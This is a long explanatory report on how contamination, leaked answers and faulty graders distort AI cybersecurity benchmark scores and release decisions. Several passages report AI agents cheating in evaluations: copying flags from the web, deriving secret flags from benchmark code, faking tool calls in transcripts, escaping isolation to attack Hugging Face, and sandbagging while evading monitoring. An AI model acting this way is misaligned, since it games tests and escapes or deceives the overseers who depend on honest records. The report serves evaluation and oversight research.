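|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Without a description, both models usually found a flaw, but most of the flaws they found were not the recorded ones. The programs were old versions, so developers may since have fixed many of these other flaws too. The first two columns show that finding and triggering a flaw was harder for these models than repairing one.

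Wang and colleagues chose reproduction partly because discovery is hard to measure. An agent's success depends heavily on chance when it can search anywhere. Fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each, which would be very expensive with AI agents. The team argues that reproduction is a reliable stand-in for discovery because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 at both. Two models are too few to establish this, although progress on CyberGym and on tests without descriptions is consistent with the claim.

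CyberGym also covers only part of what a security researcher looks for. Its vulnerabilities were all found by fuzzing, and nearly all are memory errors in C and C++ programs. A missing permission check does not crash a program, so neither a fuzzer nor CyberGym's grader would normally detect it.

### Saturation

In September 2026, Anthropic left CyberGym out of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 because the benchmark was saturated. The company now uses ExploitGym, in which agents must turn known flaws into working attacks. The 0.7-point difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on CyberGym was already too small to distinguish from chance.

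The highest score achievable on CyberGym in practice is probably below 100%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports failures caused by the test software and by descriptions that do not match the patch. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. Although depthfirst has built its own evaluation for internal use, its account of faulty tasks is consistent with the vague descriptions that Wang and colleagues found in 4% of their sample.

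Anthropic's figures also suggest that in many of the remaining failures, the agent triggered the wrong flaw. Mythos 5 crashed the program in 99.4% of tasks, including all but about nine of the roughly 244 it failed. In the standard task, an agent does not have the patched version, so it cannot check directly whether it has triggered the intended flaw. NVIDIA's agent compares each crash with the description before accepting it, which may account for part of its lead over Codex. This check helps an agent match a description but does little to help it find flaws that nobody has described.

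Similar scores on CyberGym can also hide large differences in other skills. Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. But when Anthropic asked both models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives near-saturated benchmarks as one reason people initially underestimated Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5.

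## What distorted scores mean for judging dangerous capabilities

A developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A benchmark score bears on that decision only through a chain of reasoning:

1. The model scored well on a set of security tasks.
2. It would therefore do about as well on similar targets that it has never seen.
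3. With that ability, the model or its users could seriously harm real systems.
4. The developer should therefore withhold the model, limit who can use it, or add safeguards.

Most dataset artifacts make a score an unreliable guide to how an agent will perform on new targets. An agent that passes by remembering a fix, or by finding a flag in a leftover file, will do worse on a target with no published answer. Other features of a test make it harder to judge how much harm an agent could do, even if the score does predict its performance on new targets. CyberGym gives the agent a description of the flaw, so even an uncontaminated score covers only part of what an attacker has to do.

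The decision also depends on how much the model would help defenders. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry group of AI developers, advises firms to weigh these benefits because many cyber capabilities serve both attack and defense. An inflated score on a defensive benchmark makes the benefits look larger than they are.

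| Problem with the test | Inference it weakens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates or memorized answers | From the score to new targets | Ability looks too high |
| Published solutions or leftover flags within reach | From the score to new targets | Ability looks too high |
| A grader that accepts unintended shortcuts | From the score to new targets | Ability looks too high |
| Wrong labels or invalid flaws | From the score to new targets | Either direction |
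| Refusals, weak tools, small budgets or broken tasks | From the score to new targets | Ability looks too low |
| Hints about the flaw, or targets without defenses | From new targets to harm | Danger looks too high |
| Inflated scores for detection or repair | From harm to the decision | Benefits to defenders look too high |

### A 60% score against a 50% threshold

Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a test of 200 hacking tasks. A new model solves 120 of them, or 60%. An audit then finds that the solutions to 60 of the tasks were in the model's training data. The model solved 57 of those 60 (95%) but only 63 of the other 140 (45%).

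The mixing formula for duplicates gives the same answer without the individual counts:

clean score = (0.60 − 0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.315 ÷ 0.70 = 45%

The model scores below the threshold on the clean tasks. If the total score and the success rate on contaminated tasks stayed the same, the result would cross the threshold once contaminated tasks made up more than about 22% of the test.

The model may still reach the threshold despite scoring 45% on the clean tasks. With only 140 of those tasks, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. The contaminated tasks may also have been easier, since people write most about old and famous flaws. If the model could have solved 39 of those 60 tasks without having seen the answers, it would have scored 102 out of 200, or 51%, on the full test.

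The threshold may also need correcting. If the developer chose 50% because an earlier model that scored 50% turned out to be dangerous, that model's score may have included the same contaminated tasks. The developer would then have to recalculate both scores before comparing them.

### The cost of each kind of error

An inflated score on an offensive benchmark can cause needless alarm and lead to burdensome precautions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of the Astra model's development and release for several weeks while the company strengthened protections. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. There was good evidence of danger in Astra's case, but a developer that took the same steps because of a contaminated score would cause similar delays and disruption for little benefit.

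Safeguards can also be stricter than they need to be. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks probably stopped harmless requests.

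A score that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection. The developer can add safeguards later if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and that nobody can recall it.

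An inflated score gives defenders a false sense of security. A team that believed VulRepair's published result would expect the tool to repair 44 of every 100 flaws, but it repaired only 9 to 13 of every 100 in code it had not seen. If the team had cut back on human review because of the published score, attackers could still exploit most of the flaws it was counting on the tool to fix.

Unequal inflation distorts the comparison between attack and defense. Suppose a model scores 60% at exploiting flaws and 60% at repairing them, but contamination added 5 points to the first score and 25 to the second. The real figures are 55% and 35%, so the model helps attackers more than defenders, even though its measured scores are equal.

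In the published figures, Claude Opus 4.8's secure coding score fell after the Endor Labs audit, but its CyberGym score includes no similar deduction. Comparing the two would therefore set a corrected defensive score against an uncorrected offensive one.

Endor Labs also tested Claude Fable 5 in the agent program Claude Code. The agent produced working code in 59.8% of tasks but secure code in only 19.0%. Endor Labs contrasts this with the model's high scores on the offensive benchmarks that Anthropic featured at launch. The gap is a reason not to assume that a model that attacks well also writes secure code. It does not show how much more the model helps attackers than defenders, because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty and Fable's safeguards may have interfered with some of the work.

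On another benchmark, by contrast, the models that Shi and colleagues tested were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. A fair comparison of attack and repair would use the same flaws, equally strict graders and the same contamination checks for both.

### Errors that hide ability

The invented 200-task test can also understate the model's ability. Suppose 14 of the 140 clean tasks were broken, so that no agent could pass them. The model then solved 63 of 126 working tasks, or 50%, which is exactly the threshold. If it also refused 16 of the working tasks and could have solved half of those, it was able to solve 71 of the 126, or 56%. Correcting only the contamination would have led the developer to call the model safe, although its ability was close to the original score.

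Refusals have a large effect on real scores. In Vals AI's CyberBench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19 points higher with the access Anthropic gives verified security users. Anthropic avoids this problem by turning off safeguards when it measures a model's cyber capabilities. Its September 2026 system card gives results for Claude Mythos 5.1 but not for Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, it goes to the older Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable would mostly have measured Opus.

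Weak agent software can also hide a model's ability. GPT-5.5 scored 22 points higher on CyberGym after a change of agent software. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Anthropic used the benchmark's standard agent program. This makes its models easier to compare with others, but a determined attacker would build better tools.

Agents also stop too early. On ExploitBench, a model can earn up to 16 flags for successive stages of an attack. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in one uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue each time it stopped short.

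AISI's estimates of what models can do depend on how long it lets them work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete, expressed as the time a human expert would need for them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for completing tasks with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. For that estimate, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Attackers who can pay for more tokens could get better results than the horizon suggests.

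Strict grading can also distort scores. ExploitGym gives credit only if the agent exploits the flaw it was assigned. This rules out the shortcuts seen in CVE-Bench, but it also leaves out other successful attacks that should count in an estimate of possible harm.

The timing of a test also matters. Epoch AI found that some of the disagreement over Claude Mythos Preview arose because people had tested two different versions. An early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026 was much stronger. A newer version that AISI received was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. Anyone who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners received.

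A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not find that Astra had held back in its ordinary capability tests, and Astra's high cyber scores make that unlikely. But the result makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

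### How developers and AISI use cyber scores in late 2026

Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive techniques. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but noted that it was approaching Tier 2 and was capable enough to need additional safeguards.

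Anthropic has dropped benchmarks as its models reached top scores on them. *Section 3*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran. Anthropic no longer considered Cybench informative enough about the most capable models. By September it had also retired CyberGym.

Models are quickly approaching the maximum score on some of the replacement benchmarks. In Anthropic's test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 88.4%, and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%, or 245 out of 250. The next model can score at most two percentage points higher, even if it is much more capable.

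A developer that counts only crashes can miss large differences in how much damage models could do. In Anthropic's internal test on fully patched programs, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 caused crashes at similar rates, between 78.7% and 80.0%. But Mythos 5.1 took over the program's execution in 17 cases, Mythos 5 in 13 and Opus 5 in only 4.

In November, Anthropic highlighted a newer test called CVE Rediscovery. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 vulnerabilities in the test, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. All of these vulnerabilities were already public, so pre-training contamination could have raised both scores, as it could on CyberGym. Comparing each model's scores on vulnerabilities published before and after its knowledge cut-off would help show how much it did.

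Anthropic now has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, while organizations must apply for Mythos. An inflated score might therefore lead Anthropic to put a capability behind an application process when it could have been open to all.

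OpenAI uses a threshold called "Critical", which a model can meet in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI based this on internal evaluations and expert judgment. After more tests, it concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

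OpenAI's tests of Astra show how a developer can handle a score it doesn't trust. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new test set from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. Twenty flaws are too few to give a precise success rate, but the results ruled out the possibility that Astra could attack only the older flaws in ExploitBench.

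Experts then tested Astra against a browser and an operating system that had been hardened with extra defenses, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. These results closely match OpenAI's definition of "Critical", whereas a benchmark of published flaws can only suggest that a model might meet it.

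Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifications are hard to compare. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to run complete operations, while a model can meet OpenAI's threshold by writing exploits alone. Their ExploitBench figures are not comparable either. Anthropic counted 222 complete exploits in 410 attempts by Mythos 5.1 running in the standard agent program, while OpenAI's 100% may be based on a different measure and different tools.

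In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes working with experts to estimate what each step of several high-impact attacks had cost and how much AI could reduce that cost. Suppose an attack costs $500,000, including $100,000 for writing the exploit. A model that made exploit writing free would reduce the total by only 20%. Under this approach, a developer can learn little from a perfect score on a benchmark for a single step until it knows what the other steps cost.

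Google also uses tests as early warnings. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber risk but not the "critical capability level" above it. An inflated score does less harm if an alert leads only to closer study. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broader assessment that combines these tests with an analysis of possible risks and an explicit decision about whether they are acceptable. An April 2026 update added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

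AISI evaluates models for the UK government but does not decide whether companies release them. Besides time horizons, it relies on its cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built networks where an agent must carry out a sequence of attacks after gaining initial access. The two ranges it was using in July 2026 lacked some of the protections of real networks, and Mythos Preview had already completed both. AISI has since built three more with stronger defenses. Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about equally well on them, and neither completed the hardest.

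In all of these cases, people weigh several kinds of evidence, and none of the thresholds described here is a fixed benchmark score. This protects the decision from a single contaminated test, but it also makes the decision hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers data and then decides by feel, though he thinks most of the decisions have been good. He wants to know, for instance, what result would have moved Mythos 5.2 into the next tier of biological risk. The same question applies to Anthropic's cyber tiers, which are defined in words. Without a stated score, outsiders cannot tell whether correcting an artifact would have changed the outcome.

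### Evidence from real systems

Flawed datasets make particular scores poor evidence of dangerous abilities, but they do not show that today's models lack those abilities. There is other evidence of them.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026), for example, describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a new attack on HAWK. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers, and a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with one researcher guiding it. It also found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

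Contamination cannot explain the HAWK result, because nobody had published the attack before. The result also did not depend on a grading program. According to The Hacker News (2026), two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that a result was correct, and HAWK's designers helped verify the attack. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

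The HAWK attack is still limited evidence of danger. HAWK was not in use, and Anthropic states that neither attack affects any production system. The model also worked with a researcher, which may be why Anthropic could write in September that it had not yet seen the new offensive capability that Tier 2 requires. One success is not enough to estimate a success rate, but CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, gives some idea of it. Five models broke 65% to 86% of its easier schemes but only 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones.

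Flaws in current software are closer to what an attacker would need. While working on OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, so no dataset could have contained the answers. Both were in software that people use, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had a similar experience over a longer period. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said each round of scanning with Claude in 2026 left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec also reports that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Both statements come from organizations that work with Anthropic, and neither gives a count of bugs or false alarms.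 They are good evidence that the model finds real flaws but weak evidence of how often.

By September 2026, Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Criminals' use of AI is evidence about harm rather than ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes, including cyber operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that some attackers consider the models useful, but not how much the models added to what the attackers could already do. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it noticed.

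Evidence from real discoveries has a selection problem that benchmarks avoid, because companies publish striking successes but have less reason to publish searches that found nothing. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so its score includes every failure. A clean benchmark is therefore better evidence of how reliably a model can do something, though real discoveries are better evidence that it can do it at all.

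### Whether benchmarks overstate or understate the risk

There is a good case that benchmarks overstate risk. Many published scores fell sharply when researchers removed duplicates, leaked answers or faulty graders. Even a clean score usually comes from an easier task than a real attack. For example, none of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested on recent blockchain thefts could turn a profit. Most tests also begin with a known flaw. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch AI's research, an attacker must find and exploit a flaw, but almost no benchmark cleanly measures the ability to find one. A government that used high scores to forecast successful attacks would probably predict too many.

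Many benchmarks are now saturated, so their scores can also hide large gaps between models. Epoch AI tried to get around this by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from harder tests such as ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges, so Cybench and CyberGym alone would not have shown most of it.

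Both positions can be right, because they concern different inferences and often different models. Artifacts explain much of the apparent skill of detectors such as LineVul on D2A, and nobody has shown that those systems could reliably find flaws in unfamiliar code. The most capable models of late 2026 have found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software, which shows that the ability exists. It is still uncertain how often they succeed, at what cost, and against which defenses. Old benchmarks are a poor way to measure this, whether or not they are contaminated.

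AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact but still uses them to help governments prepare, including by estimating how soon a capability will be available without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that estimate, since Moonshot AI published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. If a saturated or badly run test misses a new ability in a closed model, defenders have less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

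## How to build tests whose scores can be trusted

Each practice for building a cleaner test removes some artifacts and leaves others, so a team usually has to combine several. Testing classifiers mainly requires clean splits and correct labels. Testing agents also requires limiting what the agent can reach and checking afterward what it did.

### What each practice removes

| Practice | Artifact it reduces | Cost | What it leaves |
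|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Train-test leakage through copied code | A smaller dataset | Heavily rewritten copies |
| Keep each commit and project on one side of the split | Leakage between related functions, and clues from a project's coding habits | Scores that depend more on which projects land in the test | Code that projects copied from each other |
| Split by date | Chronological leakage | A test set limited to recent commits | Old code in new commits, and whatever a language model read in pre-training |
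| Score flawed and repaired versions as pairs | Credit for flagging code that only looks risky | A usable fix for every flaw | Added checks as a cue, and repaired versions with other flaws |
| Check labels by running the code | Label noise | A working build and a triggering input for every flaw | Flaws that cause no visible fault |
| Keep the test set private | Pre-training contamination by the benchmark itself | Outsiders cannot check the tasks | Public fixes and reports behind the tasks |
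| Use tasks newer than the knowledge cut-off | Pre-training contamination by the answers | Constant rebuilding, and few tasks at a time | Older code, familiar patterns and online lookups |
| Run agents offline | Solution contamination from the internet | Agents lose documentation and tools that a real attacker would have | Answers in leftover files, and holes in the isolation |
| Review transcripts | Solution contamination and faulty grading | Reviewers' time | Cheating that leaves no trace in the transcript |

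PrimeVul combines duplicate removal, grouping by commit and a split by date. A team can't easily predict which of these steps will matter most for its own data, as LineVul's very different results on D2A and BigVul showed. Reporting the score before and after each step shows how much that step changes it.

Some practices also conflict. Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those OpenZeppelin reported in EVMbench.

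### Which defenses fail against which contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five kinds by the defense each gets past. Four reach the model through its training data, and the agent picks up the fifth during the test. The table adds examples from security.

| Kind | Example | Defense that fails | Defense that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
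| Direct | The benchmark's tasks and answers are in the training data | Searching for exact copies, which misses reworded tasks | A private test set |
| Derivative | The tasks are private, but the training data includes the public fixes behind them | A private test set | Flaws with no public record, or tasks that no single source answers |
| Temporal | The task is to predict which library will turn out to be flawed, and the training data covers the later disclosure | Checking that the task's source material does not give the answer away | Outcomes from after the knowledge cut-off |
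| Distributional | A new challenge reuses a trick from many old ones | Writing new tasks after the cut-off | Altering each task without changing the skill it needs, then comparing scores |
| Acquired | The agent finds a published fix or a leftover flag during the test | Any defense that only concerns training data | Clean environments, network limits, transcript review and outside monitoring |

A private test set stops only direct contamination. This is a serious limit in security, where most tasks come from published fixes. A team could build new CyberGym-style tasks and keep them private, but a model might still have trained on the fix for every flaw in them.

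Distributional contamination is not always an artifact. Security researchers rely heavily on recognizing familiar patterns, and a model that notices a missing length check because it has read about thousands of them has a useful skill. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of a further ability, such as inventing new kinds of attack. Angulo and colleagues also treat whether contamination is an artifact as depending on what the score is meant to show.

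Solution contamination, also called acquired contamination, depends on how someone runs the test. If one laboratory runs a benchmark offline and another runs it with open internet access, only the second laboratory's model can look up published solutions. A benchmark's builders can't guarantee that future scores will be free of this contamination, so the people who run each test have to check for it.

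### Tasks with no published answer

Organizers hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests each year, and solutions to new challenges normally stay unpublished until the contest ends. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) built a system that enters AI agents in these contests. The agents share one team account so they don't crowd the public scoreboard. A program between the agents and the contest tracks each agent's progress separately and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge. It checks later answers itself, so one agent's success reveals nothing to the others.

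The team entered GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five contests in 2025, running each model with two agent programs. Agents had three attempts per challenge and a budget of about $3 per attempt. Their average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

Contamination may explain only part of that gap, because the live challenges could have been harder. Ratings on the contest site CTFtime suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, but these ratings are for whole contests, not individual challenges.

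Lee and colleagues also reran two of the models on the old challenges, telling them not to use prior knowledge of those challenges. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The drop is about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, so it could be due to chance. The instruction may also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge.

The evidence of solution contamination is much stronger. With a web search tool, one agent program's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and printed the answer. The higher rate amounts to 62 extra successes across the three models, so copying could account for all of them.

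CTFusion's main weakness is that nobody can repeat a live contest. A model released a month later faces different challenges, and people soon publish solutions to the old ones. The first results also cover only three older models. The percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live challenges, of which the best combination solved 17 and the worst solved 9.

Contest challenges are also puzzles that somebody designed to be solvable. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real systems instead, such as phones, routers and databases, with no planted flaws. Each challenge specifies three things:

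- the system, including its software versions and defenses
- the goal, such as reading a file in a phone's Downloads folder
- the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget

The agent chooses its own route, and a hidden flag confirms whether it reached the goal. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on one phone. If an agent that should have access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably obtained information that the browser should not reveal.

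Nobody knows in advance how hard these challenges are or whether they can be solved, so a failure on one is hard to interpret. Irregular recommends judging a model by its results across the whole set. It also estimates each challenge's difficulty from features such as the quality of the defenses and how closely researchers have already examined the code, then compares its estimates with the results.

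The challenges also go out of date, because once Irregular reports a flaw and the vendor publishes a fix, later models may have been trained on that information. Irregular therefore saves dated versions of the benchmark and considers two models comparable only if it tested them on the same version at the same time. Some challenges deliberately use old software with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately.

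In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The difference is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is fair only if the tests met Irregular's own rule about timing. Irregular evaluates models commercially and ran this evaluation with OpenAI. Outsiders can do little to check the results while the challenges and the newly found flaws remain private.

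### Answer keys and graders

A fixing commit shows when a flaw was fixed, but not when it was introduced. *VICBench* (Lu, Han et al., 2026) traces 100 vulnerabilities in 88 projects back to the commits that introduced them. A tester can then check whether a tool would have caught a flaw on the day a developer added it. The introducing commits average 253 changed lines, compared with 39 for the fixes, so the tool has much more code to search.

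Finding the commit that introduced a vulnerability is difficult. In the login library pac4j, developers wrote code in 2016 that accepted unsigned identity tokens. They moved it to another file in 2018 and fixed it in 2021. Two automatic tools identified the 2018 commit as the source because they could not follow the code from one file to another. A dataset built with those tools would label two years of vulnerable versions as safe.

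For VICBench, a programmer and an AI agent each worked through all 100 cases. They chose the same commit in 71, and a second person settled the other 29 after seeing both answers. A security engineer then reviewed 11 of the 100 and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 24%.

The better of the two existing tools had an F1 of 40% on VICBench. Lu and colleagues' own agent reached 89%, but they caution that this result is not independent because the agent helped write the answer key.

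VICBench is small, and only eight of its cases are in C++. It also assumes that one commit introduced each flaw. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) covers Python flaws that developers introduced over several commits, each of which may look harmless alone. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) has another hand-traced collection, drawn from recent fixes in 205 repositories.

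For agents that attack programs, the grader matters as much as the answer key. CyberGym's execution check confirms that an agent can trigger a flaw, but not that it can do anything harmful with it. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, gives the agent an input that triggers a known flaw and requires the agent to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorized code. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

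Each attack has to pass two checks. The agent must retrieve a secret flag that it can read only by running unauthorized code. A second AI agent then reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the assigned flaw.

Testers can also turn standard protections on or off. One protection puts a program's code and data at random places in memory so an attacker can't predict where they are. In the main test, the protections were off and agents had two hours per task. The team then reran the solved tasks with the protections on.

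| Model | Flags retrieved | Attacks that used the assigned flaw | Still successful with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 (17.5% of tasks) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 (13.4% of tasks) | 21 |

Of the three columns, the first is best for judging whether an agent can break into these programs by any route, and the second is best for judging whether it can exploit a particular flaw. The third is closest to a real attack, but it leaves out any task that an agent could have solved only on a second try.

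The judge seems accurate enough for this purpose. The version based on GPT-5.5 matched experts' verdicts on all 58 attacks they checked. The version based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that used another flaw. Only the Claude version scored Mythos Preview's attacks. At that error rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false.

ExploitGym has other weaknesses. The software vulnerabilities in its tasks are public, and the team does not have a working exploit for every task, so some tasks may be impossible. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic helped run the tests of Mythos Preview, which received an extra instruction file.

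According to Angulo and colleagues, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used information in the benchmark's published code to work out how it generated its secret flags. They could then produce correct answers without attacking the target program. Outside investigators did not establish whether this affected any reported score.

### Rules, network limits and transcript review

CAISI describes in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* how it changed its evaluations after finding cheating in its own test records. Coding tests now run fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents can install software packages and visit approved websites, because they had mostly used the internet for legitimate purposes such as these.

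CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. Its old CVE-Bench prompt did not require agents to use the flaw named in the task, and its ban on outside information was so broad that it seemed to cover the target's source code. In the new prompt, CAISI allows agents to download the source code but not to look up analyses or exploits, and warns them that causing the required effect without using the named flaw counts as a failure.

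Evaluators need to enforce rules like these, since otherwise a model that breaks them can outscore one that follows them. CAISI suggests removing the affected attempts by hand if violations are rare, and adding an automatic judge to the scoring if they are common. It also recommends deleting files that contain answers, protecting the files used in scoring, and adding checks hidden from the agent.

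*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes a tool that gives each transcript to several language models, along with the official solution, the original score, and a list of known tricks with examples of what does and does not count. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI found it useful to start with instructions that flag too many transcripts and then refine them, because people can discard a false alarm but may never notice a missed case.

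Benchmark developers can make this work easier by supplying solutions in a consistent format, preferably only on request to prevent leaks. Developers should also specify whether agents may use the internet. CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reviewing its transcripts. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

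Transcripts can also be unreliable. During the July 2026 tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. Testers of very capable agents therefore need network logs and other records that the agents cannot alter.

### A worked protocol for a new test set

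Suppose a team wants to know how often an agent can trigger recent memory flaws in open-source C and C++ programs, given the code and a short description of each flaw. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the scoring rule, the time limit and the number of attempts before collecting any data.
2. Collect fixes for flaws that became public after the latest knowledge cut-off of any model in the test. Check bug reports as well as CVE records, since people may have discussed a flaw months before its official disclosure.
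3. Reproduce each flaw. Keep it only if a known input crashes the program before the fix and not after it, and if two reviewers agree that the description matches.
4. Remove duplicates, ignoring spacing and names. Keep one task per fix and at most five per project.
5. Delete the project history, the fixed version and the known input from the agent's environment. Block the internet, but provide copies of the packages that agents are likely to need.
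6. Test the grader. The known input should pass, an agent that does nothing should fail, and someone should spend time trying to cheat.
7. Freeze the tasks and run every model under the same conditions, with network logs stored outside the environment.
8. Review every success for cheating, and a sample of failures for refusals and broken tasks.

The number of tasks depends on how precise the score needs to be. For a success rate p and a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

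n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

The team doesn't know p in advance, so it uses 50%, the value that requires the most tasks. With a margin of five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385. By the same formula, 100 tasks give a margin of about ten points.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but an agent that handles one flaw in a project may find the next one easier. If each project supplies k tasks and the correlation between their results is r, the team should multiply n by 1 + (k − 1) × r. With five tasks per project and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, giving a total of about 540 tasks from 108 projects. Running the same tasks several times shows how much the results vary by chance, but it does not replace additional tasks.

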